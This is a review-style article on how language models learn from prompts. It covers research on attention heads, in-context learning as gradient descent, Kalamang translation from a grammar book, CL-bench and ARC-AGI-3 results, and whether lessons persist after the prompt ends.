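Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average, which removes what the head contributed to that particular prompt. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

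Disabling the heads that carry function vectors lowered accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but the two groups overlapped slightly, and many heads behaved partly like both. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

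Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to what each group measured. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how accurately it answers a question after ten examples. In most of the models, disabling induction heads hurt token prediction more than disabling function-vector heads did. Disabling function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy, which is what OpenAI had tested in 2020.

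For few-shot prompts, this favours task location, but the method makes that result more likely because Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. They used separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them, but 15 of the 19 test tasks came from Todd's collection or were variations on it, and that collection consists largely of things models learn in pretraining. Induction heads might matter more in a test with arbitrary labels.

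Copies of the Pythia models saved during training suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads are related. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that copying is an easier method that helps a model develop the more abstract one. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

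### Examples as steps of gradient descent

Another proposal is that attention produces the same predictions as fine-tuning on the examples would, although the weights stay fixed. This would be a form of task learning, since fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which can fit a rule the model has never encountered.

A rule with one unknown number, *y* = *wx*, shows how this could work. Suppose the examples are *x* = 1 with *y* = 2, and *x* = 2 with *y* = 4. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent changes it to

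$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i=\eta\,(2\times1+4\times2)=10\,\eta$$

where η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.2, *w* becomes 2, and the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6. The same prediction can be written as

$$\eta\sum_i (x_i\,x)\,y_i=0.2\,(1\times3\times2+2\times3\times4)=6$$

This has the form of an attention head's output. The head multiplies each example's *y* by the product of that example's *x* and the new *x*, then adds up the results. It gives the answer that a model with an adjusted *w* would give, without calculating *w*.

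Von Oswald and colleagues generalized this by constructing weights that make a simplified attention layer perform one step of gradient descent on a linear rule. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that transformers can also learn such methods when trained on random linear problems. These results help explain how the small models in Garg's experiments could fit new coefficients.

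Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that we can learn little about language models from this, because they don't train on the test problems as the small models did. The constructed weights are also unrealistic: at the size of LLaMA-7B, two of the main tables of weights would be more than 99.99 percent zeros, far more than in the real model. Shen and colleagues add that a step of gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever their order, while rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer.

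Dai and colleagues had claimed a closer match in real language models. They found that examples changed a model's internal state in similar ways whether the model read them in a prompt or was fine-tuned on them. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with the similarity measure. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two changes point in exactly the same direction. They calculated that two changes made of random noise could score 0.25, which is higher than the real model's average of 0.19.

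With a corrected measure, the trained model averaged about 0.09 on five datasets. A model with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt, did equally well. On another measure, which compares the weights that heads give to tokens, the trained model did better, averaging 0.22 to the random model's 0.15.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning move information differently. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the error at the final layer determines how the early layers change. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones matched in-context learning better, but the similarity scores were still low. This is good evidence against the claim that language models fine-tune themselves in the ordinary sense as they read, though it doesn't rule out a looser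 resemblance.

Even an exact match with fine-tuning wouldn't show whether the examples teach a model a task. Ten translations are too few to teach a model French, even through fine-tuning, which may only make the model use the French it learned in pretraining.

### A prompt rewritten as a change in weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for any prompt, some change to the model's weights would produce exactly the same output without the examples. The model never makes this change, which is only mathematically equivalent to what it does. The proof doesn't depend on a special task or simplified attention.

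Suppose a layer multiplies the output of attention by a weight of 4. Without examples, attention gives 2, so the result is 8. With examples, attention gives 3 and the result is 12. Raising the weight from 4 to 6 would also produce 12, with no examples. Real layers use lists and tables of numbers, for which the smallest suitable change is

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

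Here *W* is the table of weights, *a* is attention's output without the examples, and δ is the difference the examples make. In the illustration, *W* is 4, *a* is 2, and δ is 1, so the change is 2. In a standard transformer, the equivalent change also includes an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a function vector.

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of changes can be written that way, and that the result holds for every prompt, even one with no task in it, and for a model with random weights. The equivalence therefore can't show that a model is learning, because it would also hold if the examples only identified a task from pretraining.

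Their experiments add some evidence of learning in a simple case. In a transformer trained to fit linear rules, the equivalent weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and reduced the error at a similar rate. They didn't test this on a language model. The equivalent change also depends on the token the model is processing, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all future questions.

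### Patterns made of random tokens

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested two explanations of in-context learning on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and on several Llama models. If in-context learning were only memory, a model would fail on patterns that can't have appeared in its training text. If it were a symbolic algorithm, which applies the same rule to any symbols, the choice of tokens wouldn't matter.

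Researchers tested models on sequences of random tokens, which are extremely unlikely to occur in any text. In the simplest task, a sequence appears once and then begins again, and the model must continue it. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did this correctly more than 90 percent of the time, which memory of the training text can't explain.

A slightly harder task shows how limited the ability was. Each example has four words followed by one of them, always from the same position, as in this invented prompt:

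```
lamp seven orbit mint -> seven
coin red hill paper -> red
glass motor tree plan ->
```

The answer is "motor". These are the percentages that two models got right:

| Position of the word | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Second | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Third | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Fourth | 90.1 | 99.1 |

For the two middle positions, Pythia was right about 25 percent of the time, as it would be if it picked one of the four words at random. A person would see the rule after a few lines. The models could learn a pattern from the prompt if it involved the start or end of a sequence, but they had great difficulty with an equally simple rule about the middle.

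Niu and colleagues found that models copied common tokens more accurately than rare ones, although Olsson and colleagues had written that the copying rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its position in the tokenizer's list, where common tokens tend to come first. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between that position and accuracy was −0.76. They concluded that in-context learning is more than memorization but less than an independent symbolic algorithm.

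The evidence against memorization is stronger than the evidence against a copying algorithm. A model trains less on rare tokens, so it may represent them poorly and have trouble telling them apart. Even a correct copying algorithm would then make more mistakes on them, much as a person makes more mistakes when copying an unfamiliar alphabet. Either way, a model's ability to use new material in a prompt depends on its pretraining.

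The gap between common and rare tokens shrank with training only until about step 20,000, and its size was similar in all models with at least 410 million parameters. Copying was nearly perfect at 410 million parameters, but translating single words after a few examples kept improving as models grew. Some of the growth in few-shot scores may therefore come from the additional information stored in larger models, such as foreign vocabulary, and not from a better ability to pick up patterns.

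The two groups also disagree about what this means for safety. Olsson and colleagues worried that a model could gain abilities from a long prompt after its developers had finished testing it. Niu and colleagues reply that pretraining limits such learning, and they conjecture that no prompt can take a model past a certain level of general ability. But they tested short patterns on models with at most 12 billion parameters, which is too little evidence to say where that level would be.

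## New languages and new rules given only in the prompt

GPT-3 could take in only about 1,400 words at once, far less than a textbook. Some later models can take in whole books, so researchers can put an unfamiliar subject into the prompt and test a model on it. If the subject wasn't in the pretraining data, the model has to get its facts and rules from the prompt, although it can still use reading and reasoning skills it already had.

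### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test based on Kalamang, a language with few speakers and almost no text online. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that the model is given a grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and must use them to translate new sentences. Tanzer and colleagues suggested that models could learn to do this from the grammar book. That would be much closer to learning a language than translating from French was for GPT-3, which had learned French in pretraining.

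A grammar book explains rules and gives many translated examples. One example in this book, about a dog that ate a fish, begins "bal se sor=at na". "Bal" means "dog", "sor" means "fish", and the ending "at" marks the fish as the object. A reader could learn what the ending does from an explanation or from enough examples.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the explanations from the examples and tested each on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could take in the whole book. They scored 100 translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one:

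| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The same examples, with notes on each part of a word | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Translated examples, word list and extra sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
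| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than its plain examples but only 0.7 points higher than the examples with notes. Removing the examples lowered the score by about 7 points in one direction and 12 in the other.

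Most of the benefit seems to have come from vocabulary. The word list alone produced at least 70 percent of the improvement that Gemini got from the whole book. Aycock and colleagues could also predict the scores quite well just from how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt. The explanations mention Kalamang words too, which may be why they helped at all. But Gemini did more than look words up, because a program that replaced each word using a dictionary scored only about 18 or 19.

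This is learning from the prompt in a fairly strict sense, because the model couldn't have already known Kalamang, and its scores tripled or quadrupled when it had the right material. But it learned words and phrases from pairs of sentences rather than the whole language, and it made little use of the stated rules. Aycock and colleagues note that people, by contrast, tend to learn such tasks more efficiently from examples with explanations.

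Gemini could make some use of grammar. In another test, it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words in the wrong order. It did best when the prompt combined the translated examples with a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its rules for word order, which improved accuracy by up to 3 points over the examples alone. The book's long explanations were written for linguists, so their form may have been part of the difficulty.

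Aycock and colleagues also compared prompting with ordinary training by fine-tuning a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang and 28.6 translating into English. Gemini, with the same pairs in its prompt, scored 26.6 and 33.1. Neither method was clearly better, and Gemini probably had an advantage in English because it already wrote English so well.

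Tanzer's test also includes a human baseline from someone who isn't fluent in Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues call this comparison somewhat flawed because the person may have learned from the test sentences. Google later asked the same person to rate both Gemini's translations and their own, which could bias the ratings. The original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each translation direction. These comparisons are weak evidence that a model learns Kalamang as well as a person does.

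Kalamang is also a human language, so a model can use what it has learned about languages in general. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) removes most of that help by generating simple artificial languages at random. Large language models did worse on them than simple programs that only match clusters of tokens. Akyürek and colleagues had trained small transformers on invented languages, and those transformers came close to a program of this kind. Training on ordinary text apparently hadn't given the large models the same skill, or at least hadn't made them use it.

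### Does in-context learning meet a formal definition of learning?

Whether such results count as learning depends partly on the definition. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning. A learner sees labelled examples and must then label new cases. It has learned the task if its error rate is very likely to stay below a set limit:

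$$P(\text{error}\le\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. In de Wynter's version, the limit must hold even if the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples, so that some kinds of case are more or less common than they were in the examples.

The definition doesn't specify how a learner should store what it has learned. A learner could change its weights, or keep the examples in a prompt and consult them each time. A language model with fixed weights can therefore be a learner in the formal sense. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, and that only experiments can show how well it works.

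This argument doesn't settle the dispute over GPT-3, because a model could satisfy the definition by using the examples to pick a rule it already knew from pretraining. De Wynter's version is also stricter than textbook versions, which usually draw the new cases from the same distribution as the examples.

For the experiments, de Wynter wrote nine tasks that use as little ordinary language as possible. In one, the model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros. Others ask whether a string contains "abcabb", whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and the main results cover 1.89 million predictions for each of four models. These are the best percentages for two of the models, beside the best of three traditional machine learning programs:

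| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Traditional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 76 | 90 | 95 |
| Find "abcabb" | 96 | 95 | 87 |
| Check a reversed string | 71 | 77 | 72 |
| Check changes to a stack of symbols | 86 | 92 | 72 |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 94 | 90 | 84 |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 93 | 92 | not tested |
| Check moves that join two parts of a maze path | 83 | 72 | not tested |
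| Check a route out of a maze | 70 | 61 | not tested |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 18 | 20 | not tested |

De Wynter deliberately mislabeled 5 percent of the cases, so a model that had learned a task perfectly should score about 95 percent. GPT-4o came close to that score when counting zeros, a version of the parity task on which one user had found no sign that examples helped GPT-3. The models also compared well with the traditional programs, which had 2,000 training examples.

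Much of the models' accuracy seems to have come from the examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models scored poorly after a few examples but nearly caught up as the number of examples grew. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than "few-shot" suggests. Random words don't identify the task, but a model could still recognize a well-known task from the examples.

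De Wynter changed the distribution by keeping the same rule but using a different mix of cases, such as mazes of another size. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. It fell almost three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts as with prompts that had only an instruction and examples, even though chain-of-thought prompts had the best scores on four of the nine tasks. Someone who understood the rule for leaving a maze could apply it to mazes of a different size from the examples. De Wynter concludes that the models relied on statistical regularities in the prompt and that in-context learning is "not a robust" way to learn.

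But the traditional programs, which do learn from their training data, also got worse when the distribution changed, on every task de Wynter tested them on except counting zeros. The results are good evidence that in-context learning is unreliable, but they don't show that it is a different kind of process from ordinary machine learning. De Wynter left out models trained to reason at length and expects them to do better, though not to overcome all these problems.

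### Fictional laws and invented manuals

The tasks in de Wynter's study have short rules that a few dozen examples can convey. Real work often depends on longer and messier material, such as a legal code or a technical manual. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents of this kind. Experts made up some of the content, including the laws of a fictional country and a new programming language. For other documents, they changed facts or chose material so recent or specialized that models were unlikely to know it. Each document and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

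GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1 percent, and the ten models averaged 17.2 percent. When Dou and colleagues removed the documents, the model they checked solved less than 1 percent. This test is a better control than OpenAI had for GPT-3's letter puzzles, because OpenAI could only guess that the puzzles were missing from the training text.

However, the scoring is very strict, which makes both figures look more dramatic. Each task has nearly 17 requirements on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them, so small shortfalls add up, as they do with exact-match scoring. A model that met each of 17 requirements 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 24 percent of the tasks, roughly GPT-5.1's score. A model that met each one 70 percent of the time without the document would solve about 0.2 percent.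 CL-bench therefore shows that models seldom do the whole job correctly, but its headline scores are a poor measure of how much they learned from a document.

In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rejected the command because it wasn't in the manual. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it. The response met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

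GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in 55 percent of its failures and misapplied something in 62 percent, with some overlap. It also broke formatting instructions in 35 percent. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements back to the tasks and documents and found that 72 percent were stated explicitly. So models often seem to have more trouble keeping track of many stated rules than working out hidden ones. The same paper tested twelve methods for helping models with this, and they gave only limited gains over putting the full document in the prompt.

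Dou and colleagues included tasks in which the model has to find a pattern, such as a law that governs electrons in a magnetic field. These resemble few-shot learning more than the other tasks do, because the prompt gives data instead of a rule. Models solved about 12 percent of the tasks in this group, which also includes simulated environments. Dou and colleagues see this as a sign that discovering rules is harder than applying them. That isn't true of every kind of data, because GPT-5.1 solved 31 percent of the tasks based on experiments, well above its overall score, but only 17 percent of those based on records of observations.

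More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only a little, from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1 percent. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

Dou and colleagues write that their test, CL-bench, supplies new knowledge but relies on the model's existing ability to reason with it, which is also true of many of these cases. That places CL-bench somewhere between the two ends of OpenAI's spectrum. A model can't recall the laws of an invented country, but it was trained on many real laws and court decisions and has learned how people apply them.

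### Games without instructions

In all of these tests, the model receives everything it needs at the start, but ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions (Chollet, 2026). The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The games use no language and require no knowledge beyond basic ideas that people share. People who had never seen the games could solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

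Models released soon afterwards did no better. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves, and 99.9 percent with a different harness.

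On the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote as it played. The Provider Adapter harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The model was the same on both, so much of its success on a new game depended on how well it could retain what it had already found out. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies.

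ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also counts how many moves Astra needed. The human baseline, from tests of about 500 members of the public, was the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96 percent of levels. It can't have won mainly by trying everything, since that would take many more moves than a person needs. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

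Astra's notes partly show how it did this. For each game, it invented a shorthand, such as "retract10 to2", to record how objects worked and what to do next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze-like game, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols as it encountered them. It had to learn these rules from the game, although many other games also have mazes and guards.

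This is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules without any change to its weights. It is weaker evidence about the ability OpenAI reported in 2020, because GPT-3 read examples a researcher had chosen and had to answer at once. Astra chose its own experiments, could reason at length between moves and could revise its ideas when a prediction failed. More reasoning didn't always raise Astra's score. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none", 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

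Astra's training was different too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning might have brought out an ability that pretraining had already produced, or it might have taught the model to explore and test ideas. If the training included many interactive tasks, it was closer than GPT-3's training to RL², the older method that OpenAI compared with GPT-3's inner loop. The scores don't show which of these happened, so they aren't evidence that a larger GPT-3 would have learned to play the games.

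Software around a model can also supply part of the skill. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which has a model play each game and can pass the rules to a second component that turns them into a working program and uses it to plan. Tycho's makers reported a score of 100 percent in July 2026 on the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance.

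ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and closed, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is rarely true of real-world work.

### After the prompt ends

None of this learning changes the model. Gemini needs the Kalamang material again in every new conversation, and Astra starts its next game with the same weights as its first.

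The limitation is easier to see in a robot. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a packing robot that can grasp every part but needs a demonstration to learn the packing order. The robot can keep that information in its current context, in a saved record outside the model or in its weights. The choice determines the resources the lesson requires, how long it lasts and whether a reset erases it. Huang and colleagues also distinguish demonstrations that identify a familiar routine from those that teach an unfamiliar rule, much as others do for language models. Either kind of lesson disappears with the context unless it is saved elsewhere.

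Critics think fixed weights matter for generality because people build new skills on old ones. A person who translated Kalamang for a year would learn its idioms, notice their repeated mistakes and find the next related language easier. A model with fixed weights would translate the thousandth document no better than the first, unless its prompt included something from the earlier ones. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many human skills take months or years to learn, so a test that ends after one game can't show whether a model could acquire them.

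Saved material can partly make up for this. A user can keep a good prompt, and a model can write notes or programs to use later. *Cartridges* used the Kalamang test to study a more compact way to store long documents. Dou and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the weights unchanged, because fine-tuning is expensive and can damage abilities the model already has.

But a prompt also becomes harder to use as more experience is added to it. On CL-bench, every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by length solved fewer tasks as the input grew. Similarly, Aycock and colleagues found that adding a whole grammar book lowered Gemini's score for translation into Guarani, a language it had some prior knowledge of, from 26.6 to 22.2. Notes therefore have to be selective, and the model has to choose what will be useful before it is given the next task.

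Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests whether systems improve with experience. It has 301 tasks in six sequences, and what a system learns from earlier tasks can help it on later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average reward, 0.196, when it relied on in-context learning, and it still led Snorkel AI's list in September 2026. The same model scored 0.185 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the extra software did not improve its score.
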